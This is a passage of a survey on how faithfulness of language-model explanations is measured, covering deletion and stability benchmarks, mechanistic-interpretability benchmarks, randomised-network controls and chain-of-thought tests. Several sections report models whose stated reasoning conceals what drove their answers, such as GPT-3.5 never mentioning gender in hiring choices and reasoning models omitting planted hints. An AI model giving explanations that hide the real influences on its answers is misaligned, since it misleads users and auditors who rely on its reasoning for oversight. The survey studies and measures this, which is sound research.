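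LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. This may be partly because LIME learns from deletions, which the benchmark also uses to score it. The scores are also not comparable across tasks. LIME scored 0.437 on a dataset whose texts average 16 tokens, where deleting a few words removes much of the content, but 0.187 on film reviews that average 774 tokens.

### The trouble with deleting words

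A text with words removed is unlike most of what a model has read. If removing words lowers the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have lost its evidence, or it may be handling an unusual input badly. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. It is another case of distribution shift, but here the shift affects the test itself.

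Comparing against random deletions partly solves this problem. If deleting the rationale lowers the probability by 0.60, and deleting the same number of random words lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80, only about 0.50 of the drop is specific to the rationale. But two deletions of the same length may not make the text equally unnatural, since removing a verb can make a sentence ungrammatical when removing an adverb would not.

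Another approach is to retrain the model. ROAR, a method Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, deletes the highlighted words from the data and trains a new model on what remains, so that the model being tested has been trained on text with gaps. If the new model does much worse, the deleted words carried useful information. But the new model may have learned to use words that the original ignored. Retraining for each proportion of deleted words also takes far too much computation for a large language model.

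Developers can also train a model on text with gaps from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in randomly masked words, so it treats a mask as ordinary input that carries no information. This is the cleanest of the solutions, but it only helps with models trained that way. A deletion test also removes exactly the most informative words, which random masking rarely does. For a model that is already trained, a tester can delete whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text, and publish the random baseline beside each score.

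### Stability as a stand-in for faithfulness

Shen and colleagues tested whether explanations stay the same after harmless changes to the text, instead of using deletion. Their benchmark has English and Chinese sentences with a missing word, which test grammar, meaning, general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. In one, a man's eyes were stabbed by broken glass, and the missing word is "blind". Annotators marked the words needed to fill the gap. Senior annotators then checked that the marked words were enough for a person to find the answer and that none were unnecessary.

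Plausibility is the token-level $F_1$ between the human rationale and the method's top words. These scores should be compared with chance, because if people mark half the words and a method picks half at random, $F_1$ will be about 0.5. With attention as the explanation method, ERNIE-base scored 0.71 on knowledge and 0.50 on grammar. The Chinese knowledge rationales cover about 52% of the words and the grammar rationales about 21%, so the explanations beat chance by more on grammar, despite the lower score.

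For faithfulness, the benchmark compares the importance ranking of the words before and after a change. The change might be adding "unfortunately", replacing "stabbed" with "pierced", or putting the sentence in the active voice. If $T_i$ and $T'_i$ are the top $i$ words in the two versions, and the altered sentence has $n$ words, the main measure is

$$\text{MAP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|T_i\cap T'_i|}{i}.$$

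Suppose the ranking "stabbed, eyes, glass" becomes "eyes, stabbed, glass". The top word differs, but the top two words are the same set in both rankings, as are the top three, so MAP is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Two unrelated rankings of the same words score slightly over 0.5 on average. Shen and colleagues conclude that all the models have relatively strong faithfulness, but ERNIE-large with integrated gradients scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on four of the five kinds of sentence, about chance level.

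This is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. A method that ranked words alphabetically would score very well without using the model, because its ranking would stay almost the same after most small changes. If adding "unfortunately" makes the model switch to different evidence, a faithful method should give a different explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the underlying assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. Shen and colleagues themselves take the high scores to mean that the models "are robust under perturbations".

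Zheng and colleagues show that a rationale can be faithful to a model even if it changes under small edits to the input. They trained two models in which a selector picks a rationale from a film review and a classifier receives only that rationale. They then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among edits that left the prediction unchanged, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. People who checked 100 edits judged that 91 kept the same sentiment and that the same rationale still applied. These rationales look unfaithful by the stability measure, but the instability comes from the model, since each rationale is exactly the text the classifier received.

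MAP therefore reflects the robustness of both the model and the explanation method. A tester could separate the two by running the deletion test on both versions of a sentence. If the explanation moves from "stabbed" to "eyes", and deleting "eyes" now matters more, the model changed its evidence and the explanation correctly reflects that change. The choice of measure also affects which method ranks higher. In ERASER, attention had lower comprehensiveness than simple gradients on all seven datasets. In Baidu's benchmark, attention had higher stability than integrated gradients for every model and every kind of sentence.

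### Ground truth without annotators

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) aims to use the task itself to determine what a correct explanation is. It takes passages and questions from SQuAD 2.0 and has a model predict only whether the passage answers the question. If it does, the sentence containing the answer should be the most important, because without it the question usually has no answer, so a good explanation method should rank that sentence first. The benchmark supplies two trained models so that every method explains the same predictions, and it uses only cases where a model correctly predicted that an answer was present.

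The main score is the percentage of cases in which a method picks the right sentence. Most methods score words, so the table shows results after adding up the word scores in each sentence:

| Method | Question-answering model | Yes-or-no classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 91.1 | 74.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.9 | 66.7 |
| LIME, 100 altered texts | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| LIME, 10 altered texts | 38.5 | 37.7 |
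| Random | 25.4 | 24.6 |

Gradients beat LIME here, whereas LIME usually won in ERASER. Limited computing time may explain much of the difference. LIME normally uses 5,000 altered texts per explanation, but Rychener and colleagues estimated that running the test this way would take close to 200 days, and LIME's score was still rising steeply at 100 texts. Small choices also affect the results. The simple gradient's score falls from 91.1% to 80.8% when each sentence is scored by its most important word instead of by the sum of its words' importance.

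The ground truth is also less reliable than it seems. Rychener and colleagues checked it by deleting the answer sentence, which lowered the yes-or-no classifier's probability by 0.62 on average. Deleting everything else lowered it by only 0.03. On average, this supports their labels, as they argue. But the classifier's outputs were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so an average drop of 0.62 implies that in more than a third of cases it still predicted that the passage contained an answer after the answer sentence was deleted. In those cases it may have been matching the topic of the question to the passage, and a faithful explanation could point to another sentence, which QUACKIE would mark wrong. The labels are based on what the model should use, which is the weakness Jacovi and Goldberg found in human rationales.

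### Benchmarks for methods that look inside the model

Word highlights link a model's input to its output but don't show what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Three benchmarks from 2025 compare mechanistic interpretability methods.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The score depends on how well the chosen circuit reproduces the model's behaviour over a range of circuit sizes, much as sufficiency tests a rationale by itself. Methods that estimate each component's effect on the output or learn which components to switch off did best.

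The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the daily limit in the leaflet model. The tester runs the model on a leaflet with a limit of two, copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the limit, and inserts it while the model reads a leaflet with a limit of three. If the method found the right place, the answer should change from three to two. This tests equivariance inside the model. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to look for the variable, performed best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite activations as a small number of active features, did no better than the model's raw neurons.

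SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests only sparse autoencoders. It applies eight measures to more than 200 of them, covering how well people can interpret the features, whether each feature captures a single concept, and practical uses such as removing knowledge from a model. Developers had usually judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations with few features. Its main finding is that better results on those older measures do not reliably bring better practical performance. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, did slightly worse on the older measures but much better at separating concepts.

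AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares internal methods with simpler alternatives on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. In concept detection, a method has to tell texts that contain a given concept from those that do not. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its replies, and a judge model rates whether each reply contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every internal method at steering. For detection, one of the best methods was simply to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

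These results count against sparse autoencoders as a way to find or control a concept that the researcher can already name. They are weaker evidence about discovering unexpected concepts, since methods that need labelled examples cannot look for something nobody has labelled. Madsen and colleagues cite newer and more worrying work by Korznikov and others (2026). In that work, autoencoders with random parts matched fully trained ones on tests of concept detection and editing, so those tests provide little evidence of what training added.

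Later entries have raised the scores on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well for finding circuits. Methods that could learn non-linear patterns brought substantial gains in locating variables. Those gains are hard to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible method can make the inserted value have the expected effect even if the model never used such a variable.

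### Explanations where there is nothing to explain

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported that some brain regions responded to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from language models. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, takes the place of the salmon. In one demonstration, a probe trained on the activations of a random BERT predicted better than chance whether film reviews were favourable. Other researchers have obtained sensible-looking word highlights, autoencoder features and circuits from random networks.

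The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T^{(b)}$ the score on random copy $b$ of $B$. The estimated p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}\geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. This comparison tests whether the finding depends on anything the network learned. ERASER's random baseline instead keeps the trained model and shuffles the explanation, which tests whether a ranking of words beats an arbitrary ranking.

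The paper applies the test to three probing experiments, with 100 random networks in each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. In the remaining experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The word embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better than random ones by the end, but they added much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

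The test measures what the trained layers add, so a failed test does not show that a layer lacks the information. Words such as "terrible" reveal a review's sentiment, and a probe can still detect that sentiment after random layers have processed the text. Researchers can make narrower comparisons by randomising only one block of layers or by shuffling the labels, and they have to report which comparison they chose.

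The paper points out that even 20 random copies can give a p-value below 0.05, but this threshold is for a single test. A researcher who examines 12 layers should correct for multiple tests, which the original salmon analysis failed to do. With the simplest correction, at least one layer needs a p-value of 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The smallest p-value 100 copies can give is 0.0099, so the researcher would need at least 239 copies.

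Several explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and randomised networks do not solve this deeper problem. The paper gives a simple example in which two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output stays correct when a researcher switches off either node and leaves the other on, so $A$ alone and $B$ alone each look like the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. The leaflet with two copies of the kidney warning created the same difficulty for comprehensiveness.

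Intervening on $A$ and $B$ separately settles this case. When the input is 0, forcing $A$ to 1 makes the output 1. The explanation "only $B$ matters" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out "only $A$ matters" in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits, with its uncertainty, instead of just the one that the method happened to return.

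The paper argues that many past fixes for these failures, such as limiting the capacity of probes, were themselves statistical remedies. This is its answer to defenders of current methods, who could say that better tools will fix the failures without a new statistical framework. The answer is persuasive for comparison with random networks, which takes little compute and catches clear errors. It is less persuasive for the full framework, because for most networks nobody can yet say which experiments would rule out all but one explanation.

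### Models designed to be interpretable

Developers could build the explanation into the model, since explaining a finished model is so uncertain. DeYoung and colleagues treated select-then-predict models as faithful by construction, because the classifier receives only the rationale, and measured only how well the rationales matched those people chose. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any other claim.

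Zheng and colleagues give a counterexample in which the rationale determines the prediction but does not explain it. Suppose the selector itself classifies the whole review, then picks the first word if the review is favourable and the first two if it is not. The classifier can then get the verdict from the number of words alone. A subtler selector could pick the three most positive words when its verdict is favourable and the three most negative when it is not, and people would find those rationales reasonable.

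Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, defined five conditions for inherent interpretability and built an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to meet them. The variables in an explanation must take part in computing the output. The explanation must predict what happens when someone changes those variables, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred in training. The human-readable labels must describe the variables accurately. Together, the variables must account for a stated share of the prediction, and the remainder must be reported.

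Just before its output, Steerling-8B represents text through labelled concepts. The score for each possible next word $y$ is a sum,

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. Suppose the word "doctor" has a score of 6, of which "kidney disease" contributes 4, "medicines" 1 and the remainder 1. Removing the kidney concept at this stage must lower the score by exactly 4, so a tester can check the explanation without deleting any text.

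Correct arithmetic does not guarantee that the labels are accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be right, but a reader would still misunderstand the prediction. The sum also doesn't explain how the earlier layers identified a text as being about kidney disease, so those layers remain unexplained, like Zheng and colleagues' selector. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers particular questions about the model, not every part of it.

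Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computing power. It also reports that its interpretability measures improved as its models grew. If these results are confirmed, a model can be made interpretable without losing much performance. But the company built the model and chose the measures, so outside researchers need to test the results, including whether the concept labels are still accurate on texts unlike the training data.

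## Testing the explanations a model gives of itself

Steerling-8B computes its answers from the concepts in its explanations. Ordinary language models aren't guaranteed to do this, but anyone can ask them for their reasons, and many write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. The stated reasons and the chain of thought both seem to make a model interpretable, because a user such as a pharmacist can read them in plain language without access to the model's internals.

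A model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, and a convincing reason may not be the one that determined the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 choose between two applicants for a nursing job 100 times. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, yet none of its explanations in either case mentioned gender.

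A chain of thought can influence a model's answer because the model reads its own steps before writing the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. Testers therefore need to find out whether the steps affected the answer and whether they leave out anything else that did.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's explanations omit influences on its answers, a tester can ask a question first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint has apparently influenced it, so its reasoning should mention the hint. The score is the share of such switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

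In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted several biases in prompts and found that models' explanations rarely mentioned them, even when the biases changed the answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test by adding hints to prompts for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 39% of the time.

Such figures depend heavily on what the tester counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted wrong answer, and scored each case in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three judge models for the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter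 test, whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, the panel method gave 94.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 74.8%. Both are far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, though the prompts and model versions also differed.

The panel method and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed most when the hint appealed to an authority or to the model's own earlier answer:

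| Source of the hint | Search plus panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor or similar authority | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |
| The scoring program | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |

In a typical disputed reply, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because the reply presents the professor's view as incidental. Every reply in the set comes from a model that had just switched to the hinted answer, so it is doubtful that the analysis was independent, and the stricter verdict seems to fit the purpose of the test better. Young does not call either method correct,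 and no people labelled the replies. The choice of method also affects rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

Models can also switch answers by chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that a model had got wrong without a hint and right with one, without mentioning the hint. The model's output was partly random, and when the researchers reran the problems without the hint, it solved 59% of them. Many apparent cases of concealed influence may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Young set the models' randomness to zero, but even a harmless addition to a prompt can change an answer. As a control, testers could add a remark of the same length that contains no hint and count how many answers change.

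A model that passes has disclosed the influences the tester planted, but it may still omit others. A general tendency to favour women for nursing jobs, for example, is much harder to notice than a professor's remark.

### Editing the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, tested whether the steps a model writes affect its answer. Suppose the leaflet model writes that a patient may take one tablet every eight hours, that a day has 24 hours, and that 24 divided by eight is three, and then answers "three".

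The tester can cut the reasoning short after the first step and make the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer as before, the later steps made no difference to it. The question may just be easy, and those steps could still correctly describe how the model works it out. If the answer changes, the missing steps influenced it, but other factors may have too.

Another test is to insert a mistake into the steps, for example by changing 24 hours to 32. A model that relies on its steps should now answer "four". If it still answers "three", it may have ignored the steps, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Answering "four" shows that the model follows the text in front of it, including text it didn't write, but not that the original steps were a full account of its reasons.

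Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning carries information that readers cannot see. The tester rewrites the reasoning steps without changing their meaning, and the answer should stay the same. A model that ignores its reasoning also passes this invariance check, so testers should also run the mistake test, which checks equivariance by seeing whether the answer changes when a mistake is added to the reasoning.

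Tests with the same name can also require opposite results. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a paraphrasing test that may invert or distort the meaning of the steps and counts an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. In the paraphrasing test for hidden information, an unchanged answer is the desired result.

### Changing a concept in the question

A tester can also change something the question already contains, as in the nursing example. Matton and colleagues developed this into a score that compares how much each concept affects the answer with how often the model's explanations imply that it does.

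Their method uses GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and write counterfactual versions, each of which removes or replaces one concept and leaves the rest alone. The tested model answers every version 50 times. If $x$ is the original question, $x_{c\to c'}$ the version in which concept $C$ changes from $c$ to $c'$, and $V'$ the set of alternative values, the causal effect of the concept is

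$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}\sum_{y}P(y\mid x_{c\to c'})\log\frac{P(y\mid x_{c\to c'})}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

The inner sum runs over the possible answers $y$ and measures how much their probabilities change. It is zero if they don't change. In the nursing example, swapping the genders shifts the split between the two applicants from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, which gives an effect of about 0.42 with natural logarithms.

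The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, over the original and altered questions, that present the concept as a reason. It is zero for gender. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in a question. It is high if the model mostly cites concepts that matter, and negative if it mostly cites concepts that matter little. A question may contain only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues estimate the score with a statistical model that also uses data from the other questions in the dataset.

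One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The rich man checks the oven, the low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to decide who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: implied effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: causal effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
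| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| **Faithfulness score** | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing and never their wealth, although only their wealth had much effect on its answers. The plain correlation of its three pairs of numbers is −0.5, and taking the other questions into account changes it to −0.34. Claude's answers hardly depended on any of the concepts, so there was almost nothing to correlate. Its score of 0.45 must come largely from other questions, and the 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

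GPT-4o almost always replied that the answer could not be determined because the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Its caution therefore depended partly on that mention, probably because of its safety training, but its explanations left this out.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. Although GPT-3.5 scored highest on social bias, it was more likely than GPT-4o to leave out the influence of a stereotype, which may be the more harmful omission. In one medical case, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, the concept with the largest effect on its answer (0.32), but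 always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A high score shows that a model's explanations cite the right concepts from GPT-4o's list. It does not cover influences outside that list, such as the order of the answer options, or establish that the model combined the concepts the way it described. GPT-4o also reads the explanations, and its errors can shift the score. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, because changing one may not reveal an influence they share.

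### Human labels for single chains of thought

Someone reading a single chain of thought needs to know whether that chain is faithful, which an average over a dataset cannot show. For FaithCoT-Bench, two specialists labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. They labelled a chain unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if its steps did not really lead to the answer. A mistaken chain could still count as faithful. Their final agreement was very high, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97, but by then they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

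These labels are informed guesses from the text. In one example, a model's explanation describes the Irish as an ethnic group who love dancing and rejects the correct option, that there is no ethnic group in which everyone loves dancing. The annotators called this unfaithful, saying that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", but they could not observe whether the model had chosen its answer first. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies here too.

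Shen and colleagues compared the labels with the results of several automatic tests, including one that reorders the answer options. The table summarises the kappas they report for 16 combinations of model and subject. The averages are simple means of those values.

| Test | Average kappa | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting mistakes | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.36 |
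| Removing steps | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Answering early | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0.39 |
| Reordering the options | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.23 |

Of the 80 values, 23 are below zero and another 22 are below 0.1. The negative values are probably mostly noise, because random guesses scored between −0.21 and 0.07 on the same data. The highest value comes from inserting mistakes in algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before. In subjects that depend more on knowledge, an edit often affects a step the model did not need.

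A judge model that read the whole chain agreed with the human annotators much better, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.67 on the logic and algebra questions. But the judge prompt printed in the paper contains much the same definitions as the annotators' instructions, and the judge reads the same text they did. Good agreement therefore shows that a judge can apply the annotators' criteria, but it is weak evidence that those criteria identify what produced the answer.

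### Right answers, wrong answers and reversed scores

Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the released labels and found that 69% of the unfaithful chains had led to wrong answers. The totals in the original paper imply only 52%, so the share depends on the version of the data. The researchers also found that the codes for right and wrong answers were reversed in the documentation, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

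Unfaithful labels are so common among wrong answers that a metric can appear to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly detects mistakes. Angdembay and colleagues measured how well different methods detect unfaithfulness using the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, and none of the automatic metrics scored higher. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored 0.782 without seeing the right answer.

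The researchers then analysed right and wrong answers separately. Among right answers, three metrics partly distinguished faithful chains from justifications added afterwards, with scores between 0.63 and 0.67, but two of them worked only when the researchers reversed their intended direction. Among wrong answers, no metric detectably beat chance, although the samples were too small to exclude a modest effect. The judge's score fell from 0.830 on right answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

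The step-removal metric gives the clearest case of a reversed score. If a chain has $T$ steps and ends in answer $a$, the metric is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a\mid\text{all steps})-P(a\mid\text{all steps except }i)\big|.$$

A high value, taken as a sign of faithfulness, means that removing single steps changes the probability of the answer a lot. Yet among chains that ended in correct answers, those labelled faithful averaged 0.230 and those labelled unfaithful averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem works out a missing step again, so removing the step changes little. A model that is justifying an answer it could not reach by itself may need every step. If so, the metric measures how strongly the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is an honest account of how the model reached the answer.

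The annotators' labels may have been influenced by seeing which answers were right. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the pattern also appears with a separate yes-or-no label, but that label comes from the same benchmark. Their stronger evidence comes from testing the metric on chains that all ended in right answers, some written without help and others after a hint that the chain didn't mention. The scores again ran in the wrong direction, at 0.389 and 0.251 for two models. They acknowledge that this evidence is not fully independent either, because the unaided chains came from problems the model could already solve, where removing a step should matter less.

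Testers can easily produce unfaithful reasoning to train detectors on by giving a model the right answer and telling it to write a justification. However, probes trained to recognise such justifications from a model's activations did not recognise reasoning chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on answers that changed after a hint recognised them in some cases. So a detector can do very well on artificial examples and still fail on the reasoning that models write unprompted.

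### Two metrics and an internal intervention

Comparing two automatic metrics can also reveal contradictions without any human labels. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares two metrics for explanations that models write of their own answers. One averages three checks, including whether the model changes its prediction when the explanation supports a different answer. The other edits the explanation to support a different answer, gives the edited version to the model in a new session, and marks the original explanation faithful if the model switches to that answer.

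Across six benchmarks and four models, the two metrics produced opposite labels for about half of the explanations on average, partly because of where the pass marks were set. The metric with three checks produces a score from 0 to 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of scores in each dataset as faithful. If the other metric passes three quarters of the explanations, the labels must differ for at least half, even if every explanation in the top quarter passes both. A faithful-or-unfaithful label therefore depends on the metric and its threshold, and correlating the underlying scores would be a fairer test of agreement.

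Researchers can avoid judging the text by intervening inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five open models answer questions directly and again after a chain of thought, and kept the cases in which both answers agreed. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that were active at the moment of answering in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer $\hat y$ fell:

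$$\Delta p=P(\hat y\mid\text{all features})-P(\hat y\mid\text{shared features removed}).$$

Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features active in only one run. The effect was generally largest in the middle to late layers. However, the degree of overlap between the runs hardly predicted the effect, so measuring overlap alone would tell a tester little about whether the shared features mattered. When overlap was above the median, the drop in probability was also above the median in 54% of cases, compared with about 50% if the two were unrelated.

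Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful, but both runs end in the same answer, so some of the shared features may represent that answer. Removing those features would make the answer less likely whatever the chain contained. A useful control would be to replace the chain with irrelevant text that leads to the same answer and see whether the drop is just as large.

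### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Suppose a patient tells the leaflet model that the answer is probably two tablets a day. The model argues for two in detail, based on the patient's age, and never mentions the suggestion. Turpin and Chen and their colleagues would call this unfaithful because the reasoning omits the suggestion, which changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava disputed this in 2025. They argued that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and found that unmentioned hints still influence answers through the written reasoning. On this view, the patient's suggestion led the model to write an argument about age, and that argument caused it to answer "two", even though the chain doesn't mention the suggestion. Any explanation has to leave something out, and people also explain decisions without listing everything that made them think of an argument.

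Testers can separate these possibilities by giving the model the argument about age without the patient's suggestion. Suppose the model answers "two" 20% of the time with neither, 80% of the time with the suggestion, and 70% of the time with only the argument it wrote after the suggestion. The suggestion raises the rate by 60 points and the argument alone raises it by 50, so the argument accounts for most of the suggestion's effect. If the rate with only the argument were 25%, the argument would add just 5 points and account for little of the effect.

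That experiment shows whether the reasoning matters, but the omission can still be harmful. A pharmacist who checks the argument about age may find its flaw and correct the dose without knowing about the suggestion. But someone auditing a hiring tool needs to know that gender influenced the choice. If the model would have argued differently for a man, a long argument about experience does not help the auditor and can be as misleading as a false explanation.

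A benchmark therefore needs to specify which property it scores. The share of influential hints that a model mentions is a disclosure rate, while the effect of editing the reasoning steps measures how much the answer depends on them. Either can be high when the other is low, so calling both "faithfulness" makes results look contradictory when they measure different properties. Young recommends publishing the classifier's full instructions and a range of results from at least two classifiers. For DeepSeek-R1, that range would be 74.8% to 94.8%.

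### What readability leaves out

Some developers use "interpretability" to mean that people can easily follow a model's reasoning. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models to divide their solutions into labelled parts. The models restate the problem, list the facts, make a plan, work through it, give an answer, and then assess their own confidence. For comparison, the researchers trained otherwise similar models to write ordinary reasoning.

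Sun and colleagues scored readability by showing pairs of solutions to a judge model, QwQ-32B, which picked the one that was easier to follow. For every model size, it picked the structured solution in most cases. The researchers also checked the format automatically, and over 99.7% of solutions had every part in the right order. These properties are useful because mistakes are easier to find in a well-organised solution. But the readability score comes from a judge model, so it needs checking against people who try to follow the reasoning.

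Comparing two texts does not show a judge what produced the answers. A model could choose an answer first and then write a well-organised justification for it. Sun and colleagues recognise this and score faithfulness separately, partly by checking whether the working follows the model's own facts and plan. But that check only compares parts of the text with each other, so an invented but consistent justification can pass.

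Their results also show that a format score can rise without the model following its earlier sections more closely. Training rewarded the model for naming those sections in its working. On a set of competition problems, the share of the smallest model's solutions that referred to the restatement rose from 7% to 94%. Yet the judge's ratings of how well the working followed the restatement, the facts and the plan were already high and hardly changed, at 0.98, 0.99 and 0.95 before this stage of training and 0.98, 0.99 and 0.94 after it.

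Sun and colleagues also ran a hint test in which an "authoritative professor" supplies the right answer. On competition problems that a model solved only with the hint, the four-billion-parameter structured model mentioned the hint 96% of the time, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. For the largest model on graduate-level science questions, the rates were 86% and 82%. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to the list of facts, which leads the model to write down everything it was given, including the hint. A model that copied the whole prompt into that list would mention every hint, but a reader still couldn't tell which of the listed facts had changed the answer.

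## Checking the scorer and the size of the error

Most of the scores in the preceding sections depend on labels from people, verdicts from judge models, or both, and either can be wrong. A tester should first check whether the labels are right, then whether the judge's verdicts match them, and then whether the difference between two models is larger than chance would produce. The order matters because a narrow confidence interval doesn't make a score accurate if the judge is unreliable.

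### Are the labels right?

The usual evidence for good labels is that two annotators agree. Raw agreement, the share of items to which both give the same label, is high whenever one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

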